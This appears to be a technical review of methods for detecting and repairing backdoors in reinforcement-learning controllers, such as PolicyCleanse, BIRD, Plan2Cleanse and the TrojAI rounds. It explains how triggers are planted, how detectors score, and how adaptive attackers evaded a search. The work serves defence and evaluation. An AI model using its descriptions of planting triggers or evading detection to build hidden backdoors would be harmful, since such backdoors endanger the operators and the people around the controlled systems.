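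Guo and Huang tested two versions of each backdoor. In the learned version, one network contains both behaviors. In the hard-coded version, an if-statement switches from a clean policy to a separate harmful one when the trigger appears. The table shows average AUC.

| Method | Atari, learned | Atari, hard-coded | MuJoCo, learned | MuJoCo, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.71 | 0.50 | none | none |
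| PolicyCleanse | none | none | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| SHINE | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The older methods were built for tasks unlike this one. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger in a whole network, so Guo and Huang took the pattern it recovered and flagged steps that produced similar neuron activity. For the hard-coded version, they replaced Neural Cleanse with a variant that needs only queries. They appear to have scored steps with SHINE's first stage, the model that explains an episode's outcome, rather than with its trigger search. They excluded BIRD because it needs the critic.

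The comparison disadvantages PolicyCleanse the most, because PolicyCleanse judges a policy by its rewards over about 50 steps and Guo and Huang kept only the first four after each trigger. They wanted to catch a backdoor before it made the policy lose the game. An AUC of 0.72 on those steps doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a few random seeds were enough to identify most backdoored policies. It also isn't an independent check, since Junfeng Guo is the first author of both papers. The comparison made for Plan2Cleanse, in the same kind of contest, is the more useful re-run of PolicyCleanse because a different group ran the search for its intended purpose.

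Guo and Huang attribute the scores of 0.50 to the fact that a hard-coded backdoor involves no learning, which they say leaves an optimization method nothing to exploit. That reasoning fits a search that follows a network's gradients, but PolicyCleanse uses only the policy's behavior. A likelier reason is that an if-statement can require an exact match. A humanoid's trigger consists of 17 numbers per step, and no search would match them all exactly. A learned backdoor is easier to find because the network also responds to similar movements.

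If so, a hard-coded rule is not always hard to find. A rule that shuts the coolant valve between 131 and 132 °C covers a range, which random sampling finds as easily as it would in a learned network. A buyer who receives the controller's files could also look for the if-statement. Reese and colleagues similarly excluded backdoors built into a network's architecture from their program because inspecting the network's structure would reveal them.

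### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI, the IARPA program that Reese and colleagues describe, separated the people who built detectors from those who tested them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For each round, the testers trained a large set of clean and backdoored models and divided it into three parts. They published the training models with labels, kept the test models for scoring, and held back a third set to check whether detectors had overfit the test models.

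Developers uploaded each detector in a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. NIST's server ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine without network access, then returned the score. Reese and colleagues withheld the models from developers, who could otherwise have intervened manually or spotted a backdoor by looking at a model's inputs and outputs. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models.

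A team could submit about every 12 hours and learned something from each score. If a round has 80 test models and half of them have backdoors, a detector that guesses at random gets an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The best of 60 such submissions, one month's worth, would typically reach about 0.65. Scoring detectors on the extra holdout models exposes this kind of luck.

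Hidden models resemble the published ones because the same team trained both sets for the same task. For most rounds, developers could also study dozens or hundreds of labeled examples, which the buyer of a single reactor controller doesn't have. A good score in the program therefore shows that a detector works on new models of a familiar kind, but not that it would work on an unfamiliar controller.

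### The reinforcement-learning rounds

Four rounds used control policies, 1,912 of them in total. The sizes below are averages from the total size of each round's files.

| Round | Trigger | Training, test and holdout models | Size per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | all observed values multiplied and shifted | 238, 238, 238 | 0.3 MB |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | cross of five lava squares | 222, 296, 296 | 69 MB |
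| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | pattern of wall colors | 48, 48, 48 | 33 MB |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | bystanders in formation around a robot | 80, 80, 80 | 1 MB |

The first three rounds use grid worlds, where the agent picks from a short list of moves. In LavaWorld, it observes a 7 × 7 patch of squares, each described by three whole numbers. Only Safety Gymnasium has continuous observations and actions.

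The program's two main approaches to detection were trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis computes features from the network's weights, without running the policy, and trains a classifier on the labeled models to tell clean ones from backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues give results for three such detectors on the two lava rounds. One summarizes each layer by statistics such as the largest weight and the average. Another uses histograms of the weights, and the third applies logistic regression to individual weights that separate the labeled models well.

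| Detector | AUC, LavaWorld | AUC, Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weight histograms | 0.98 | none |
| Individual weights, standard setup | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Best competing result listed beside the third detector | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues say the histogram score is a leaderboard result, but they don't make clear whether the other two detectors' scores also come from hidden models. They don't say which method got the perfect score on Randomized LavaWorld either.

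Scores fell in the second round, when the trigger became a pattern that the environment can produce by itself and the models were about 200 times larger. In another experiment, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets worse as networks grow, because small changes spread over many weights are harder to see. The second-round results can't show which of the two changes mattered more.

AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is to a buyer with one controller, because it measures whether backdoored models rank above clean ones, and that buyer has nothing to rank. Cross-entropy, the program's original measure, scores each stated probability and penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that answers 50 percent for every model gets 0.69. On Randomized LavaWorld, the detector based on individual weights had a respectable AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy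 was also 0.69, so its probabilities were no better by this measure than a constant answer of 50 percent.

### Whether inversion was the better approach for controllers

Reese and colleagues judged that inversion was arguably the most successful approach across the competitive rounds as a whole, especially as models grew larger in the later phases. Many of those models were image classifiers and language models. The judgment doesn't apply to LavaWorld, where weight analysis scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so no inversion method could have done noticeably better. On Randomized LavaWorld, an unidentified method beat the weight detectors, but it could have used either inversion or weight analysis.

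Weight analysis was also faster on small policies. The detector based on layer statistics took about ten minutes to process all the LavaWorld models. PolicyCleanse needs about six hours for one full search, so a single search on each of 80 policies would take 20 days on one graphics processor. Inversion, however, returns a candidate trigger that an engineer can replay in a simulator, whereas weight analysis returns only a probability. The developers of one weight detector suggest using a fast check of the weights to pick out suspicious models, then inversion to confirm them.

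### Safety Gymnasium

The Safety Gymnasium round is the closest of the four to the problem of a machine controller. A wheeled robot has to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle, and the simulator places all three at random. The robot's lidar covers the full circle around it and reports the direction and distance of the target, the obstacle and any bystanders on separate channels. The policy sets the speeds of the left and right wheels independently, so each action is two continuous numbers. The robot receives a large reward for reaching the target and a large penalty for hitting the obstacle, and smaller rewards along the way encourage it to move toward the target and stay away from the obstacle.

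In normal operation, the bystanders wander and never get in the robot's way. To plant the backdoor, the testers made the bystanders flank or follow the robot and reversed the reward during those periods.

The detection scores in the table above all come from other rounds, so they don't show whether weight analysis or inversion works on a controller with continuous observations. One reason to expect weight analysis to do well is that the policies are about 1 MB each, closer in size to those in LavaWorld than to the much larger ones in the second round. However, the classifier has only 80 labeled policies to learn from, about a third as many as in either lava round. The testers also used a different training algorithm, which could leave different traces in the weights.

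Scores from a small test set are imprecise. If 40 of the 80 test policies have backdoors and a detector's true AUC is 0.80, its measured AUC will usually fall between 0.70 and 0.90. Two detectors that differ by 0.05 in this round could easily rank in the opposite order on another 80 policies.

The reversed reward would probably do little to guide BIRD's search toward the formation. The attacker's reward for hitting the obstacle is about as large as the normal reward for reaching the target, so a critic trained on those rewards would assign similar values to triggered and normal situations. A search that scores real rollouts under the ordinary reward doesn't have this problem.

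Such a search looks feasible. If the trigger involves two bystanders, the earlier estimate of about 4,900 random formations applies. The backdoored robots that Ashcraft and colleagues tested nearly always responded to the trigger, so one rollout per formation should be enough to detect a match.

A clean robot fails in about 1 percent of episodes, which would produce around 49 false leads among 4,900 formations. Replaying each of those formations twice on fresh seeds would remove almost all the false leads, provided the failures were due to chance and not the formation. The search would take about 5,000 rollouts per policy, or 400,000 for 80 policies.

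Anyone can try this on the Safety Gymnasium training set, which NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) makes public. According to NIST, a known percentage of its policies contain a known trigger. The set would also avoid a weakness in the PolicyCleanse experiments, where the clean and backdoored policies were trained with different methods. For this set, the testers trained both kinds with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. If a search set off failures in the backdoored policies but not in the clean ones, fragility from imitation training could not explain the difference.

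## Whether the recovered trigger is the planted one

When a search returns an input that makes the reactor's controller fail, a defender needs different evidence for each of three possible conclusions: that the policy has a backdoor, that the input activates it, and that the input is the trigger the attacker planted.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The policy has a backdoor | Searches on similar clean policies rarely find anything as harmful |
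| The recovered input activates the backdoor | The input works on fresh seeds, does little to a clean policy, and leads to the same actions as the planted trigger |
| The recovered input matches the planted trigger | The two are much alike, or training the policy to ignore one also makes it ignore the other |

A buyer doesn't know the planted trigger, so only researchers who planted it themselves can make the comparisons that involve it.

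A search may reach the correct verdict on a backdoored policy by finding an ordinary weakness instead of the backdoor. If an experiment scores only verdicts, this counts as a success.

A recovered trigger can also activate the backdoor without matching the planted one. Suppose a search on the reactor controller returns a box from 131.5 to 132 °C and from 0.80 to 0.82 mol/L. Every point in the box lies inside the planted region, so every replay activates the backdoor. But the box covers only a fifth of that region, because it spans half of the planted temperature interval and two-fifths of the concentration interval. The box is enough evidence for a buyer who would reject any backdoored controller, but an operator who plans to keep the controller and set an alarm on the recovered box would leave four-fifths of the planted region unguarded.

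Reese and colleagues describe a more extreme case in a traffic-sign classifier. The planted trigger was an image filter, but they used optimization to find a small patch on the sign that had the same effect.

### How closely recovered movements resemble planted ones

For PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues exposed backdoored policies to both the recovered and the planted movements, and the policies' rewards fell in a similar way after each. This suggests that the recovered movements activate the backdoor. However, a humanoid that falls loses reward in much the same way whatever made it fall. Comparing the joint commands that follow each trigger would give stronger evidence.

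They also compared the movements themselves using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data on a plane and tries to keep neighboring points together. In all four games, the recovered movements were clearly separate from ordinary ones. For humanoids, they lay close to the planted trigger. For ants, the planted trigger lay on the boundary between the ordinary and recovered movements, so it was more like normal play than the recovered movements were.

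The search won't necessarily stop at the planted trigger, because it optimizes for lost reward, not resemblance to that trigger. The ant policies may respond to a broad range of unusual movements, with the planted trigger near the edge of that range. Alternatively, the search may have found a separate weakness. The plot can't show which explanation is correct, partly because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups.

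An exact match was impossible for humanoids because the planted triggers were 25 steps long by default, while the searching opponent acted for only ten steps. Guo and colleagues leave the recovery of identical triggers to future work.

For Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues measured how closely recovered sequences resemble the planted one. In each setting, they compared one planted sequence with 100 recovered sequences and 100 ordinary sequences from a clean model. The table shows the average L2 distances.

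| Setting | Planted to recovered | Planted to ordinary | Recovered to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.88 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Humanoid | 2.51 | 3.70 | 4.37 |
| Radio network, high responsiveness | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Radio network, moderate | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Radio network, minimal | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the search rediscovers the true backdoor pattern. The recovered sequences are closer to the planted trigger than ordinary sequences are, but they are still 67 to 79 percent as far away.

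Completely unrelated sequences could produce the same ordering. In a space with many dimensions, the squared distance between two unrelated sequences is roughly the sum of their squared distances from a common center. Suppose the planted, recovered and ordinary Ant sequences lie 1.18, 1.47 and 2.07 from the center, in unrelated directions. The distances between them are then

planted to recovered: √(1.18² + 1.47²) ≈ 1.9  
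planted to ordinary: √(1.18² + 2.07²) ≈ 2.4  
recovered to ordinary: √(1.47² + 2.07²) ≈ 2.5

which agree with the measured values to one decimal place. The other four settings allow a similar solution. The ordering may therefore show only that ordinary behavior is more vigorous or more varied than either kind of trigger.

A better test would check, for all ten backdoored policies in a setting, whether each recovered trigger is closer to its own policy's planted trigger than to the other nine. If the recovered triggers were unrelated to the planted ones, five or more of the ten would match correctly about 0.2 percent of the time.

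The best matches come from methods that examine data containing the trigger. SHINE's match scores of 0.93 and above came from recorded failures. For Atari games, Chen and colleagues' Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 cells, paints over one cell at a time, and keeps only the frames in which exactly one cell changes the policy's action. In between 70 and 94 percent of these frames, that cell contained the planted patch, compared with about 2 percent by chance. This identifies the trigger's location but not its exact pattern, and it works only if the trigger is already on the screen.

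### BIRD's removal test

For BIRD, Chen and colleagues first tried to repair the policy simply by adding the recovered trigger to the observations and retraining under the real reward, which penalizes the harmful action. The policy improved when the recovered trigger appeared, but it still failed when the planted one did. Adding random noise to the recovered trigger during retraining didn't solve the problem. They found that retraining removed the response to the planted trigger only when the recovered trigger was very similar to it.

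They then compared the neurons that each trigger activated most strongly and found a large overlap. They conclude that different triggers can use some of the same connections to produce the harmful action. The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a layer of 100 neurons, two randomly chosen sets of 20 would share four on average. But if 15 neurons are among the 20 most active for every observation, any two inputs will share at least those 15. Measuring the overlap between the planted trigger and ordinary observations would show how much of the overlap is specific to the backdoor.

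The final repair method uses this overlap. It records the network's activity with the recovered trigger present, resets the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero, and retrains the whole network:

maximize  return with the recovered trigger present  
subject to  KL(new policy ‖ original policy) ≤ ε

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the original's. Chen and colleagues compute it on clean states to preserve normal behavior.

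The table shows win rates for two of the scenarios. The planted trigger is present in every column except the first. Ordinary retraining uses no trigger.

| Scenario | No trigger | No defense | Ordinary retraining | Retraining on recovered trigger | Same, with neurons reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 29.5% | 46.7% |

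If the recovered trigger had matched the planted one, retraining on it would have taught the policy to act properly when the planted trigger appeared. On COMA, this retraining worked hardly better than retraining with no trigger. The policy had learned to handle the recovered trigger but still failed on the planted one, so the two must differ in a way that affects the policy's behavior. Yet COMA is the scenario in which BIRD's detector made no mistakes, identifying every backdoored policy even though the recovered triggers were not close enough to the planted ones to remove the backdoors.

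On You-Shall-Not-Pass, retraining on the recovered trigger restored 36 percent of the lost wins, compared with 5 percent for ordinary retraining. This suggests that the recovered trigger partially matches the planted one. An exact match was unlikely because the planted trigger in this game is an opponent's behavior.

Retraining might also have been too weak to remove even the correct trigger. Retraining on the planted trigger, without resetting any neurons, would test this. But similar triggers did work, so a mismatch between the recovered and planted triggers is the more likely explanation.

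With the same recovered trigger, the reset raised the win rate on COMA from 6.7 to 90.7 percent. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the search found the planted trigger. Resetting the neurons most active on ordinary observations instead would show whether the recovered trigger was needed to choose which neurons to reset.

### Natural triggers in clean policies

A natural trigger is an input that makes a model fail even though nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a satellite image classifier that learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It might then classify a military base that has a soccer field as a school, and someone who knew this could build a field on a base to cause this error.

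Controllers have such weaknesses too. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked clean policies in simulated robot contests, including You-Shall-Not-Pass and humanoid sumo wrestling. These policies had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. According to AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the attacking opponents trained for less than 3 percent as long and beat most of the policies while flailing on the ground.

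In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the attacking opponent won 86 percent of its games against a normal runner but only 1 percent against a runner that couldn't see the opponent's position. The normal runner lost because of what it observed, not because the opponent physically blocked it. A defender who saw only the runner's behavior could easily mistake these losses for the effect of a backdoor.

PolicyCleanse trains its opponents with the same algorithm in these two games, yet Guo and colleagues found no triggers in clean policies. The waiting period may explain the difference, because their opponent has to stop after ten steps, while the attacking opponents of Gleave and colleagues could keep moving for the whole game. PolicyCleanse would therefore correctly reject a natural weakness that an opponent can exploit only by moving constantly. A search that holds a false reading throughout a reactor rollout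 could mistake a natural weakness for a planted trigger.

Plan2Cleanse also searches much less. For a humanoid, it runs 1,000 episodes of ten steps, or about 10,000 steps per seed, while 3 percent of the victims' training would be 20 to 41 million steps. It may have raised no false alarms partly because its search was so short. A defender who searches longer to find rarer backdoors will probably find more natural triggers too.

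Natural triggers are usually less reliable than planted ones, at least in image models. Reese and colleagues optimized small patches for clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Once they excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, both kinds of model were about equally vulnerable. Patches the size of the planted triggers reached very high success rates only in backdoored models, and the planted triggers themselves nearly always worked. A trigger that works on almost every replay is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than one that works half the time. However, requiring that level of reliability would miss the least responsive backdoors in the radio network.

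### Whether the clean test policies were varied enough

The false-alarm rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose one controller in 100 has a backdoor and a search catches 95 percent of them. Guo and colleagues' results on 50 clean policies in one setting are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8 percent. At that rate, only 14 percent of the search's alarms would be correct, compared with 91 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean policies with no alarms.

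Within each game, the clean policies used to test PolicyCleanse shared one network design and one training algorithm, so zero alarms on them is little evidence that a clean controller from another vendor would also pass. Testing more policies of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

Chen and colleagues don't say how many clean models they used for Plan2Cleanse, and one of their Atari results comes close to a false alarm. When they showed a clean policy the trigger patch, exactly one cell changed the policy's action in 18 of 1,000 frames. Each of these frames counts as a vote for that cell, and the patch received nine votes. They dismiss this because nine frames are less than 1 percent of the total, but the patch received only 14 votes in the test of a backdoored policy with a square trigger. Their stated rule accepts a trigger if one cell receives more votes than any other, so it would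 find a trigger in the clean policy unless the other nine votes all went to a single cell.

The results of Reese and colleagues show how varied clean models can be. Across the first 12 rounds of TrojAI, which didn't include controllers, at least half of the teams misjudged each of 126 clean models, out of 1,730 (7 percent). The share per round ranged from 1 to 14 percent. The teams often misjudged the same models, so combining detectors wouldn't necessarily remove these errors.

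In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In others, many of them shared a training dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues don't claim that either caused the errors.

A harder test for controllers would include clean policies with different network designs and training methods, some of them adversarially trained. The policies that Gleave and colleagues attacked would be a good addition because their weights are public and many of them lose to opponents that move strangely, even though nobody planted a backdoor.

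### Attackers who know the search

Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse against an attacker who knew how it works. The attacker evaded it in all four games, using one policy per game, but doing so reduced the attack's effectiveness by more than 19.6 percent in every game. Guo and colleagues argue that this leaves attackers little incentive to evade PolicyCleanse.

An attacker who needs only one serious failure might accept that loss of effectiveness. The loss was also found for only one type of attack, tested in four robot games, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might evade the search and remain just as effective.

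Chen and colleagues tested BIRD against an attacker who anticipated the neuron reset. The backdoor was again weaker. With the trigger present, the policy averaged 170 in Space Invaders, compared with 19 under the standard attack. BIRD raised the score to 512, close to the 582 the policy scored without a trigger. This experiment tested only the repair, so it doesn't show whether such an attacker could avoid detection.

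### What a null result permits a defender to say

When a search finds nothing, the defender can rule out only the backdoors that the search would probably have found. Suppose 5 percent of controllers from some source have a backdoor, and a search that never raises false alarms catches 95 percent of them. If the search finds nothing in a controller, the probability that it has a backdoor falls to about 0.3 percent. If the search can find only half of the kinds of backdoor an attacker might use, all equally likely, and catches 95 percent of the backdoors of those kinds, the probability falls only to about 2.7 percent.

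A defender has to measure the detection rate on similar controllers. With access to the weights, the defender could plant known triggers in 20 copies of the controller and run the search on each. If the search finds all 20, its detection rate for triggers of that kind is at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Other kinds of triggers would need separate tests.

If the recovered trigger has no effect after a repair, the planted trigger may still work. On COMA, replaying the recovered trigger would have suggested that simple retraining had worked, but the planted trigger still defeated the policy in most games. The defender should run a new search from the beginning instead of replaying old candidates. Reese and colleagues warn that even then, defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

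Random sampling supports the most precise claim. Suppose a defender starts the simulated reactor from 3,000 states drawn uniformly from stated ranges, runs each for 400 steps, and sees no overheating that a good controller could have avoided. The defender can then say with 95 percent confidence that no trigger region covering 0.1 percent or more of those ranges reliably causes such overheating in this simulator. If a trigger causes overheating from only half of the states in its region, the limit rises to 0.2 percent. The test doesn't rule out smaller regions, falsified readings, rhythmic changes in the feed, or damage that appears after 20 hours of reactor time.
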